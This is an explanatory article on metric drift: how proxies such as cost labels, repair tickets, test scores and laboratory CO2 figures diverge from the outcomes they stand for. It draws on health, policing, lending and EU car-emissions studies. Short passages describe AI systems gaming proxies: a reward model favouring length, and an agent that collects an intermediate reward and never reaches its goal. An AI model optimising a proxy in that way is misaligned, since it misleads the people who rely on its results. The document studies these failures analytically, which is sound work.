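# Metric drift and the gradual loss of human oversight in long-running automated decision systems

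## What is metric drift, and what does human oversight have to check?

Metric drift occurs when a measure gradually stops reflecting what it stands for, but stays in use and its readings still look good. Institutions can rarely observe what they want directly, so they use numbers they can collect and compare. A hospital does this to find the patients who most need help, and a regulator does it to keep the air clean. Software now makes or prepares many of the decisions based on such numbers, often for years and in volumes too large for any staff to read. The people who oversee it have to check both its decisions and whether the number behind them still means what they think it means.

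Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software that gives every patient a risk score. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one widely used product. Its developers had fitted it to predict patients' costs, but health systems used the scores to find the sickest patients. Sicker people usually cost more because they receive more care, but sick people who do not get care can have low costs. Stoyanovich and Wood, in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a reader for a data-science course, reprint the study beside a comment by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who point out that treatment will always appear inexpensive when a patient cannot get it.

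Obermeyer and colleagues had the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the quantity it predicted and the patients' later health records, a combination outside researchers seldom get. They compared Black and White patients with the same score, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically put forward everyone above the 97th percentile and asked doctors to consider everyone above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3 percent more active chronic illnesses than White patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8. The researchers then simulated a ranking without the disparity by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two at the margin were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7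 to 46.5 percent.

The algorithm predicted costs well, and about equally well for Black and White patients, without using race as an input. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995. The fault was in the label, the quantity that developers train a model to predict, here cost. Black patients generated $1,801 a year less in costs than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate cost forecast ranked them below White patients who were no sicker.

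To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained new models that differed only in what they predicted. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of those with the top 3 percent of scores when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. The illness model was only modestly worse at finding high-cost patients. Those it ranked highest accounted for 12.1 percent of all costs, against 16.5 percent for the cost model. The manufacturer repeated the original analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label that combined health with cost reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758.

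Later work, including the reanalysis in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, calls this fault label bias. It is a case of initial misfit, a gap that exists from the first day because someone chose the wrong proxy, rather than drift. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American medicine spent less on Black patients at the same level of need, so cost was probably a poor label when the developers picked it. The study pools its three years of data, so it does not show whether the gap then grew, shrank or stayed the same.

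### Outcome, proxy and gap

The outcome is what people want a system to achieve, which here is care for the patients who need it most. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the outcome, here medical cost. A proxy becomes a target once people or a system try to improve it or match it more closely, as the developers did when they fitted their model to cost. The gap is the difference between what the proxy shows and what an independent measure of the outcome shows.

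An independent outcome measure is evidence about the outcome that the optimised system neither produces nor influences. Establishing that independence takes some work. Obermeyer and colleagues counted illnesses in health records and looked at laboratory values such as blood sugar. They also ran tests to rule out a large effect of the care programme on those values, because a programme that made its high-scoring patients healthier would have distorted the comparison. Even so, a diagnosis depends on seeing a doctor. If Black patients had poorer access to care, the records probably missed some of their illnesses, and the true gap in health was then larger than the measured one.

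In metric drift, the gap between a proxy and what it is meant to measure widens while the proxy stays in use. In an invented example, a city housing department repairs faults in its flats, and its managers try to raise the share of faults that the repair system lists as resolved. Once a year, inspectors from another office visit 300 randomly chosen addresses and check how many of the faults are actually fixed.

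| Year | Listed as resolved (proxy), % | Found fixed by inspectors (independent measure), % | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 78 | 2 |
| 2 | 84 | 80 | 4 |
| 3 | 88 | 81 | 7 |
| 4 | 91 | 80 | 11 |
| 5 | 93 | 77 | 16 |
| 6 | 95 | 73 | 22 |

A manager who looks only at the proxy sees six good years. Tenants are also better off up to year 3, but the gap between the proxy and the outcome is already widening. This is drift, because the outcome is falling behind the proxy even while it improves. The outcome declines from year 4, and by year 6 it is below where it started. This can happen without anyone lying, since contractors may close a job once they have made a repair, and hurried repairs fail within weeks.

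The inspectors' figures have limits of their own. With 300 addresses, chance alone can move the result by about 4.5 points either way, so the gaps in years 1 and 2 could be noise, and year 3 is the first that is hard to explain away. And if the inspections had begun only in year 6, the department would have found a gap of 22 points without any means of telling whether it had grown or had always been there. One independent reading can reveal a gap. It takes at least two, some time apart, to show drift. (Where low readings are good, as with exhaust emissions, the signs reverse and the proxy reads lower than the truth.)

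### Goodhart and Campbell

Most writing on metric drift draws on two observations from the 1970s, which people often confuse. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, wrote in 1975 that a regularity found in past statistics "will tend to collapse" once somebody uses it to control events. Goodhart (1984), a reprint of the paper in *Problems of Monetary Management*, starts with the new approach to monetary policy that the UK authorities adopted in 1971 and the trouble they had in running it. The Bank had found a stable relation between the quantity of money, incomes and interest rates, and within a couple of years it broke down. The psychologist Donald Campbell argued in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) that the more a social indicator counts in decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and "the more apt it will be to distort and corrupt the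 social processes" that it should be tracking. Goodhart's regularity can fail even when everyone reports honestly. British banks began to compete harder for deposits after 1971, which changed what the money figures meant without anyone falsifying them. Campbell's claim also covers dishonesty and damage to the work being measured. In one of his examples, burglars got lighter sentences for confessing to unsolved crimes, some of which they had probably not committed, because confessions raised the police clearance rate. The popular wording, that a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target, comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997 and obscures this difference.

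### Checking decisions and checking the target

In case review, a person checks individual decisions and may override them. In target review, a person checks whether the target still represents the outcome. An institution can do a lot of case review without doing any target review. For example, a supervisor in the housing department could open every ticket from year 6, confirm that a contractor attended and filled in the form correctly, and find no mistakes.

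Doctors at the hospital reviewed information from the records of patients who scored above the 55th percentile and considered whether to enrol them. Obermeyer and colleagues found that 19.2 percent of the patients who entered the programme were Black. Random choice among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3 percent, while choosing those with the most predicted illness in each score band would have produced 26.9 percent. So the doctors corrected a small part of the bias at most, and with a reported p-value of 0.83 for the difference from random choice, even that part may be chance. Administrative rules also affected who enrolled, so the figures don't reflect the doctors' judgement alone. It is hard to see how the doctors could have done much better, because a doctor seeing one patient can't detect a fault that shows up only when someone compares thousands of patients with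 equal scores.

Evaluating the whole model does not help either if the evaluation does not question the target. The Society of Actuaries assessed the ten most widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, and judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. Even a perfectly careful assessor could have passed the algorithm by that measure.

Reviewing the target does not have to be a large project. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes a method for comparing candidate labels and tests it on this same problem with 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. It reports that small samples are enough to identify the least biased label. But someone has to think to question the current label and have a second one to compare it with.

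Several things make the question less likely to come up. Reviewers tend to accept a machine's output over other evidence, which psychologists call automation bias. Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, observed that governments which have vouched for a reform beforehand have a strong reason to avoid finding out that it does not work. Niu (2026), in *The Chancellor Trap*, argues that officials keep the formal right to sign, but whoever selects the records, drafts the options and defines acceptable performance decides most of what they approve. When this happens slowly, Niu calls it procedural drift. This seems right as a description of how case review can continue after target review has lapsed, but the evidence is thinner. It consists of episodes from Chinese imperial history and a comparison of countries from 2016 to 2024, in which more capable and more digitised states had fewer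 publicly recorded AI failures. Such states may hide their failures better, as Niu suggests, or they may just have fewer.

### What metric drift is not

Like metric drift, four other problems can produce a good score alongside a bad result. They call for different remedies, and even many examples of one are not evidence for another.

Initial misfit, as in the health algorithm, comes from choosing the wrong metric. The developers could have caught it at the start by testing cost against illness. Years of monitoring for change might never have revealed it, because the misfit could exist without anything changing.

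In deliberate cheating, someone knowingly makes the number false. Campbell's *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* describes the Texarkana schools experiment, in which contractors earned money for pupils' gains on a test and taught them the answers to items that would appear on it. Cheating can widen the gap between a proxy and its purpose year after year, and it often mixes with honest effort. But a case that consists of fraud shows what people will do for money when nobody is watching closely, and provides little evidence about whether a proxy stops serving its purpose when everyone follows the rules.

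When a sensor breaks or an update introduces a bug, the gap between a metric and what it is meant to measure jumps, and engineers can look for what happened that week. Drift widens the gap gradually, so there is no particular week to investigate.

Loss of predictive accuracy is the hardest to distinguish from metric drift, partly because machine-learning engineers also call it drift (concept drift or data drift). A model learns a relation from past data, the world changes, and its predictions get worse. If an expensive new drug comes onto the market, for example, the health algorithm may start to underestimate costs. Ordinary monitoring detects these errors, and retraining on recent data corrects them. Metric drift occurs if clinics close in poorer districts, so that less is spent on patients there at the same level of illness. Engineers can retrain the model until it forecasts cost perfectly,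 but the gap between cost and need will still have widened, and accuracy reports don't measure that gap.

Loss of accuracy becomes metric drift when an institution keeps using a number as a proxy for an outcome while independent evidence shows the two diverging. This definition covers both the retrained model in the second example and a risk score that nobody retrains but everybody still reads as a measure of need. It applies whether the two diverge because the world changes or because people trying to improve the proxy put their effort into whatever raises the number.

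### Five questions for any case

Telling these apart in a real institution comes down to five questions:

1. What did the institution measure?
2. What did it want?
3. What independent evidence shows a gap between the two?
4. How did the gap move over time?
5. Who was checking, what did they check, and who found the fault?

Most published cases provide poor evidence of whether a metric drifted over time. A scandal usually leads to one good independent measurement, taken at the end, and people then assume that a slow decline came before it. Without an earlier measurement, they can't rule out that the metric was a poor fit from the start.

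*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* names three groups who might have caught the fault in the health algorithm: data scientists who may not have seen how unequal access to care would affect a cost label, compliance staff who may not have known how to audit for it, and clinicians who may not have known that a low score could reflect missing treatment. This explanation is plausible, but it was made in hindsight, and the original study did not test what any of these people knew. The study does document that actuaries checked cost predictions and doctors checked patients. The people who compared scores with illness were outside researchers working with a hospital's data, and they had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished.

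## Why does optimising a proxy widen the gap over time?

The cost label in the health algorithm was a poor proxy from the start, but the hypothetical housing department began with a good one. Its figure was initially within two points of what inspectors found, and the gap grew to 22 points while managers worked to raise it. Several processes can cause this, and most don't require anyone to be dishonest.

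Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four:

- Regressional: choosing whatever scores highest on the proxy also means choosing large errors. A team that drafts basketball players on height alone, an example from *Embedded Agency* (2019), will get some tall players who can't play.
- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy leaves the range in which anyone observed its relation to the goal. A wind gauge that reads too low in gales stops tracking storm damage just when the damage is greatest.
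- Causal: someone acts on the proxy, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link. A teacher who raises pupils' marks does not raise what they have learned.
- Adversarial: other people, with aims of their own, respond to the proxy. In a story about colonial India that may not be true, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money.

The four kinds often occur together, and the boundaries between them depend on who is acting. The teacher's case is causal if the teacher set the target, and adversarial if a ministry set it and the teacher is responding to it. The adversarial kind includes fraud, which is different from drift, but also people who keep to the rules and put their effort into what is measured.

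The causal kind is easy to miss because the correlation between proxy and goal can be real. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the relationship between the two as non-causal, so intervening on one may fail to affect the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example from language models. If informative answers tend to be long, a model trained to score answers may learn to favour length, and selecting by its scores then yields longer answers that are no better.

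### A worked example

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional kind as a measure that equals the goal plus random noise. Suppose 10,000 people apply to a college, which admits the 100 with the highest test scores. Let M be the score, V the applicant's ability and E everything else that affects the score, so M = V + E. V and E are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 0.25.

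Scores then have a variance of 1.25 and a standard deviation of 1.118. The top 1 percent of a normal distribution averages 2.665 standard deviations above the mean, so the admitted applicants have a mean score of 2.665 × 1.118, or 2.98. Ability accounts for 1/1.25, or 80 percent, of the variance in scores, and for the same share of the admitted applicants' lead over the average applicant. Their mean ability is therefore 2.38, and the other 0.60 of their mean score is luck.

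Now some applicants start paying for coaching that raises scores without raising ability. Some buy a lot of it and others none, which raises the error variance to 1. (If everyone bought the same amount, all scores would rise together and the college would admit the same people.) The standard deviation of scores becomes 1.414 and the mean admitted score 3.77. Ability accounts for only half of that, so the mean ability of those admitted is 1.88. The score the college reports has risen by 26 percent, while the ability of the people it admits has fallen by 21 percent.

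| Error variance | Share admitted | Mean score (M) | Mean ability (V) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | top 10% | 1.96 | 1.57 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | top 1% | 2.98 | 2.38 | 0.60 |
| 0.25 | top 0.1% | 3.76 | 3.01 | 0.75 |
| 1 | top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 |

In the first three rows, the college only becomes more selective. The gap widens, but ability rises in proportion to the score, so the reported gain is real but overstated. The damage in the last row comes from a change in what produces a high score.

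Harder selection is harmless here only because the errors are normally distributed, which makes huge errors very rare. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the result depends on how often very large discrepancies between measure and goal occur (the tail of the distribution). With a long enough tail, the top scores come mostly from error. The paper distinguishes a weak form of Goodhart's law, in which optimising the measure further does nothing for the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal.

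*Embedded Agency* says regressional error seems the easiest kind to beat, because anyone who knows how noisy a measure is can discount its scores accordingly. The college would do this by multiplying its scores by 0.8, a factor that comes from the years before coaching. If it kept using that factor after coaching began, it would expect a mean ability of 3.02 but get 1.88.

### When the proxy leaves something out

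The problem remains even when the proxy has no noise. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses a proxy that perfectly measures some of what people want and omits the rest. In the paper's model, a person values several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. A constraint limits how much of all the attributes there can be at once, and each attribute has a minimum level. A machine changes the world step by step until the proxy, which counts only some of the attributes, is as high as possible.

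They first prove that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the process would not have settled, because the machine could lower that attribute a little, use the freed resources to raise a counted one, and get a higher proxy score.

That alone need not leave the person worse off, since the gains might outweigh the losses. Their main theorem gives the condition under which they do not. Suppose that, for any level of overall value, however low, going far enough in any direction always leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. Then optimising any incomplete proxy eventually brings the person down to any given level or below, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. (Mathematically, the set of possible states at least as good as each level has to be compact.) Diminishing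 returns usually produce this condition, because when people already have plenty of something, a further unit is worth less or requires giving up more of everything else.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a recommendation system that affects advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Overall value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are both costly to measure, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. With invented starting values and a floor of zero, it might go like this:

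| Revenue and quality, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Overall value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Up to the second row, the proxy works well and users gain. By the third row, the proxy has risen sevenfold, but overall value is back where it began. The last step raises the proxy by 0.1 and lowers overall value by almost 2 points.

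Optimising for revenue makes a feed less diverse because revenue and diversity compete for the same limited attention and space. The proxy doesn't reward lower diversity itself, but it places no value on attention given to diverse content, so the system shifts that attention to whatever raises revenue. If revenue could grow without using any attention or space, the system could increase it indefinitely without reducing diversity.

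The theorem covers what happens when optimisation runs to the end, but not how long that takes. Real institutions run out of money or interest long before then, and laws or professional standards may keep things that a target omits from falling below a minimum level. The theorem is therefore better evidence about the direction in which optimisation pushes than about how far any particular organisation will go.

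The size of the error in a proxy is also a poor guide to the damage it causes. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent earns a large reward for reaching its real goal, but then has to spend a very long time in an ordinary state. The proxy is correct except that it also gives a twentieth of that reward for being at an intermediate step. The agent earns the highest average proxy reward by staying at the intermediate step and never reaching the goal. The example was designed to produce this failure, so it shows only that a small error can be enough to cause it.

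### What time adds

A gap can open the first time anyone uses a proxy to make a choice. It widens over years partly because the search continues after the easy improvements have run out. In the recommendation example, the same proxy and method did good at first and harm later. An institution that tested its proxy in the early years would have found, correctly, that it worked. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a statistical version, in which analysts fit a simple curve to past data and leave out terms that are tiny in the range they have seen but large in the range where optimisation leads.

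People also adapt to new policies. British banks changed how they competed for deposits after 1971, and Goodhart's monetary relation stopped holding. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made the general argument, now known as the Lucas critique, that a relation estimated under one policy reflects how people behaved under that policy, and their behaviour changes when the policy does. In the usual example, a government notices that unemployment was low in years of high inflation and tries to create jobs by letting prices rise. Once workers and firms expect the inflation, they build it into wages and the extra jobs disappear. Data from before the policy change can't reveal this, because nobody yet had a reason to react.

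Predictions can also change what they predict without anyone trying to beat a rule. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls such predictions performative and gives the example of a bank that charges more interest to applicants who look risky. The higher payments make those applicants more likely to default.

The paper's example uses a biased coin, but it works equally well with borrowers. Suppose a bank lends to two groups of equal size. At the same interest rate, 70 percent of one group and 30 percent of the other would default. These rates are unrealistically high to keep the arithmetic simple. The bank sets each group's interest rate according to its forecast of how many will default. The interest it charges raises the group's true default rate by 2.5 points for every 10 points the forecast is above 50 percent, and lowers it by 2.5 points for every 10 points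 the forecast is below.

The bank forecasts 70 and 30 percent, sets its prices, and observes 75 and 25. It retrains its model on those results, forecasts 75 and 25, and observes 76.25 and 23.75. After a few more rounds, forecasts and results meet at about 76.7 and 23.3 percent. Anyone who monitors the model sees its average forecasts get steadily closer to the results until they agree. But almost seven in every hundred borrowers in the riskier group now default because of what the bank charges them.

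Perdomo and colleagues call this end point performatively stable, meaning that the model is the best possible fit to the data its own use produces. Another model may still have a lower error on the data its use would produce. Here, forecasts of 90 and 10 percent would have an average squared error of 0.170 instead of 0.179, even though the true rates would then be 80 and 20 percent. The error would be lower because these forecasts would push the groups further apart, which makes individual borrowers easier to predict. A bank that judged its model by this error alone would therefore have a reason to use forecasts that make its risky customers riskier.

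In their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that performative prediction covers more than Goodhart's law. When a navigation app sends everyone leaving a concert down the same side road, the road jams and the forecast fails, though no driver manipulated anything. They also note that the basic framework assumes the response to each new model doesn't depend on earlier ones. Any gradual change in this framework therefore has to come from repeated retraining, and a richer framework is needed to represent slow changes in habits or institutions.

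Feedback loops in training data arise when a system's decisions determine what it observes. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends patrols to places with many recorded incidents. It models the process as an urn in which each ball represents a recorded incident and the ball's colour shows which of two areas the incident was in. Every day someone draws a ball at random, sends the patrol to the area of that colour, puts the ball back, and adds another of the same colour if the patrol finds a crime.

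If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of patrols is random, with odds that depend on the records at the start, so no one can learn from the urn that the rates are equal. If patrols find crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the second area eventually gets every patrol, although it has only 52 percent of the crime. This can take a very long time. If each area starts with ten records and the model follows its average rates, the second area would reach two thirds of the patrols only after around 30,000 recorded incidents.

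The divergence was much faster when Ensign and colleagues used figures from Oakland, California, and let old records drop out. They used estimates of drug use as the true crime rates and police records as the starting balls. The area with the most records had 609, and the runner-up had 379. The top area therefore started with 62 percent of the combined records, while its correct share of patrols was 57 percent. In simulations over 1,000 days, its share of patrols rose to 100 percent, so metric drift widened the gap from 5 percentage points to 43. They also paired the same area with a randomly chosen one that had only 7 records. In that pairing, it started with 99 percent of the records against a correct patrol share of 61 percent, so nearly all of the gap was initial misfit.

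Calls from residents do not depend on where the patrols are, and in the simulations, giving them the same weight as crimes found by patrols reduced the error but did not remove it. These simulations are not evidence of what any police force did. The model also makes the optimistic assumption that patrols and residents record crime at its true rate everywhere.

### Why the proxy does not show the gap

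In the college example, scores had a variance of 2 after coaching spread, and admitted applicants had an average score of 3.77. Suppose instead that nobody had bought coaching and that ability had come to vary more, with a variance of 1.75, while the error variance stayed at 0.25. Scores would follow exactly the same curve, with a variance of 2, and admitted applicants would again have an average score of 3.77. But their mean ability would be 3.30, which is 38 percent higher than at the start, rather than 21 percent lower as it was with coaching.

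Every figure the college can compute from its scores is the same in both cases, so testing more applicants or analysing the results more finely would not help. Statistical monitoring might show that something had changed, but not which of the two had happened. To find out, the college needs information about V from a source that coaching does not affect, such as how students do in their second year.

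Forecast errors are no substitute for measuring outcomes, and they can mislead in either direction. The bank's model made smaller errors as the bank made its customers worse off. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate and give them extra help. If the help works, those pupils graduate and the predictions are wrong. An administrator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the system was failing.

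### When a proxy stays useful

Optimising a proxy does not always make it a bad target, though Goodhart's law is often quoted as if it must. With stable, normally distributed errors, the college kept getting abler students however selective it became. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition is necessary as well as sufficient, so where it fails, some incomplete proxies can be maximised without permanently lowering overall value. For instance, if giving up a unit of one thing always yielded an equally valuable unit of another, the trade would never reduce overall value.

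The gap also depends on whether improving the proxy itself improves the outcome. Vaccinating a larger share of children against measles prevents measles, and still does when a health service makes that share a target, as long as staff record vaccinations honestly. Raising the share of pupils who own a bicycle would do little for their health if bicycles are common in healthy families only by coincidence.

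Limited optimisation helps for a different reason. *Embedded Agency* points out that typical outcomes stay within the range where the proxy is known to work, and that optimising too hard leads outside it. A college that used the test to exclude weak applicants, and chose among the rest in some other way, would give people less reason to buy coaching. The recommendation system would have done best by stopping at the second row of its table. It is hard to know when to stop, though, because the proxy rises smoothly through that point.

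Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. The first is for the machine to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and perhaps unknown. The second is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing the attributes that matter most in the present state of the world. At the start of the recommendation example, the designers had chosen the right attributes, because a little more of the shared resource added seven times as much value when used for revenue or engagement quality as when used for diversity or well-being. At the second row, it added the same value in all four uses, and from then on the proxy was out of date.

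"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that regularly replacing the proxy leads to steady improvement under two conditions. The machine must not waste resources, so whatever it takes from an attribute the proxy omits must go into one the proxy counts. It must also work slowly enough for people to revise the proxy before the world has changed much. If the machine can waste resources without limit, the only safe instruction is to switch it off immediately. The method also assumes that the people revising the proxy can see the whole state of the world, including everything the proxy omits. In a real system, they would have to pay to measure those omitted things.

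Refitting a proxy in this sense differs from retraining a model on new data with the same label. Retraining can, within limits, cope with people who adapt to the model, but even a model that settles still predicts the label it started with. Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on 18,357 real credit records with simulated applicants, who could alter three of ten features, such as the number of open credit lines, to look safer without becoming any likelier to repay. The model settled after a few rounds of retraining when applicants reacted weakly to it, but never settled when they reacted strongly. Evidence from real lending models under this kind of pressure comes from the American subprime market.

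When the way data are collected causes the problem, it may be possible to correct the data. If patrols go to one area 90 percent of the time, Ensign and colleagues propose discarding 90 percent of the incidents found there and 10 percent of those found in the other area, so that extra patrols no longer create extra evidence. In their urn simulations, this brought each area's share of patrols back to roughly the correct value. With a version of PredPol, a commercial policing product, the results fluctuated noisily around the right level. The correction assumes that patrols find crime at its true rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that it might stop working if patrols overlook more crime in some areas than in others.

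## How have industrial measures drifted from what they stood for?

For every model year since 2001, researchers have compared the official carbon dioxide (CO2) figures of new cars in Europe with the fuel the cars burn on the road. Few other cases have independent measurements over such a long period, so this one can show how the gap between the two changed over time as well as how large it became.

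### What the laboratory measures

The EU wants cars to produce lower emissions on the road, and it uses official figures from a laboratory test as a proxy. In the test, the car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. Until 2017, new models went through the New European Driving Cycle, 20 minutes of gentle acceleration and steady cruising that reached 120 km/h only briefly.

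Carmakers promised voluntary cuts in 1998, and in 2009 the EU made the proxy a legal target by limiting the average emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. The limits apply only to laboratory figures. A manufacturer that exceeds its limit now pays €95 per gram over the limit for every car it registered that year. The pseudonymous blogger LeRaffl (2026) calculates in *Good on Paper* that a company that sold a million cars and missed its limit by 5 grams would owe €475 million. Some governments also base car taxes and subsidies on the laboratory figure.

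Manufacturers could lower that figure in many legal ways. The old rules let them run the test in a warm room, with the air conditioning off and the battery fully charged, and then declare a value up to 4 percent below the laboratory's result. Engineers set the rollers' resistance by measuring how quickly the car slowed when coasting on a track, and they could fit low-friction tyres for that measurement. Some real improvements also saved more fuel in the laboratory than on the road. Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stationary, save a lot of fuel in a test where the car stands still for about a quarter of the time, but hardly any on a motorway.

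There were so many of these options that manufacturers could use a few more each year, and the gap could keep widening while everyone followed the rules. Volkswagen's defeat devices, which reduced nitrogen oxides only when the software detected a test, were deliberate cheating and involved a different pollutant.

### The gap under two tests

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, has published most of the evidence on the gap between laboratory and road emissions. Its 2017 report found that cars from 2001 emitted about 9 percent more on the road than in the laboratory, while cars from 2016 emitted 42 percent more. According to CleanTechnica's *ICCT* (2017), the data covered more than 1.1 million vehicles in eight countries, and less than half of the reduction claimed since 2001 had happened in practice.

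From September 2017 the EU phased in a new test, the Worldwide harmonized Light vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which is longer and faster than the old one and gives manufacturers less flexibility. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Dornoff, Valverde Morales and Tietge, 2024) compares official CO2 values with fuel logs for about 162,600 cars that German drivers kept on Spritmonitor, a free website. For cars built in 2018, real-world emissions exceeded the official values by 32.7 percent under the old test and 7.7 percent under the new one. By 2022 the gap under the new test had grown to 14.1 percent.

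ICCT returned to the question two years later with a much larger source. Since 2021 new cars in the EU have carried on-board meters that record their lifetime fuel use and mileage. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, analysed readings from about 8 million cars registered from 2021 to 2023 and updated the German series as well. The main results for cars without a plug are as follows:

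| Evidence from the road | Published | Test | Gap, by year of car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several sources, eight countries | 2017 | Old | 9% (2001), 42% (2016) |
| German drivers' logs | 2026 | Old | 4% (2001), 37% (2016), 30% (2018) |
| German drivers' logs | 2024 | New | 7.7% (2018), 14.1% (2022) |
| German drivers' logs | 2026 | New | 8% (2018), 12% (2023) |
| On-board meters, whole EU | 2026 | New | 18% (2021), 19% (2023) |

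The gap rose from 7.7 percent in 2018 to 14.1 percent in 2022 in the German logs, and the trade magazine New Energy World reported a gap of "around 20%" for the meter data. Most of the difference between the last two figures comes from the change of source, so the three together don't show that the gap more than doubled in five years. For cars of the same years, the meters give a gap 5 to 7 points higher than the logs. Díaz and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Spritmonitor's users mostly own their cars, while companies register around 60 percent of new cars in Europe. In earlier ICCT work, company cars had a gap about 8 points larger than private ones.

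The two German series don't match either. The 2024 study assumed slightly more CO2 per litre of fuel than the 2026 study did. That accounts for two to three percentage points, about enough to bring the 2024 study's 14.1 percent down to the newer figure. But it should have lowered the 2018 figure by as much, and that figure barely changed, so the two teams' methods of cleaning and matching the data must matter too. The earlier study's 2022 result was also based on only about 2,700 cars.

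The gap still rose within each source, by about 1.5 points between 2021 and 2023 in both the meter data and the newer German series. The German gap levelled off in 2024. The meter figure for 2023 is the least certain, because only 13 percent of that year's cars had reported by then, and cars that send data wirelessly tend to be expensive. The simple average for 2023 is 22.9 percent, but weighting the cars by how many of each kind Europeans bought lowers it to 19.2 percent.

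*Real-world fuel consumption and energy consumption of passenger cars* (Steinmetz, Onverwagt and Bhoraskar, 2025), a study by the research institute TNO, used Dutch records from fuel cards that businesses give their drivers. In this fleet, however, the gap shrank from the start of the new test until early 2022 and has grown since, to about 15 percent for petrol cars and 10 percent for diesels. One possible reason is that the EU based manufacturers' later targets partly on the laboratory values they declared for 2020. High values that year would mean easier targets from 2025 on, so manufacturers may at first have had an incentive to declare higher emissions. A lower motorway speed limit, introduced in March 2020, may also have helped to shrink the gap, since Steinmetz and colleagues found that it cut emissions by about 3 percent.

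If they are right about the targets, the new test looked better in its first years than it was, and part of the gap's growth since 2021 comes from an incentive that has ended. In the newer German figures, the gap grew by about 2.2 points a year under the old test and 0.8 points a year under the new one. Replacing the test therefore removed most of the gap at once and probably slowed its growth, but did not stop that growth.

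### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

Plug-in hybrids have a battery that drivers can charge from the mains and an engine for when it runs down. The laboratory can measure emissions in each mode, but it cannot measure how often owners will plug the car in. The official figure therefore depends on the utility factor, an assumed share of driving that uses the battery:

official CO2 = utility factor × CO2 in battery mode + (1 − utility factor) × CO2 in engine mode

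In LeRaffl's example, a car emits almost nothing on the battery and 160 grams per kilometre (g/km) on petrol. Its official emissions figure is 40 g/km if the assumed electric share is 75 percent, but would be 120 g/km if the assumed share were 25 percent, even with the same car and driver.

The rules set the factor using a curve that assigns a larger share of electric driving to cars that can travel further on their battery. A manufacturer that fits a bigger battery therefore gets a lower official figure even if its customers never charge the car. Peter Mock, head of ICCT's European office, said in September 2026 that newer models with longer electric ranges had not led to more electric driving in practice, according to Autocar Philippines' *Plug-in hybrid cars emit more pollution than official CO2 ratings*.

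Steinmetz and colleagues used fuel purchases to estimate how much of their distance individual models covered on electricity. They compared a car's fuel use when it runs mainly on the engine with its average over all driving. For the BMW 330e, the figures were 7.59 and 6.13 litres per 100 km, so drivers covered about 19 percent of the distance on electricity. The same method gave 31 percent for the BMW X5 and less than 10 percent for the 740Le. These are business drivers with company fuel cards, who have less reason than private owners to save petrol.

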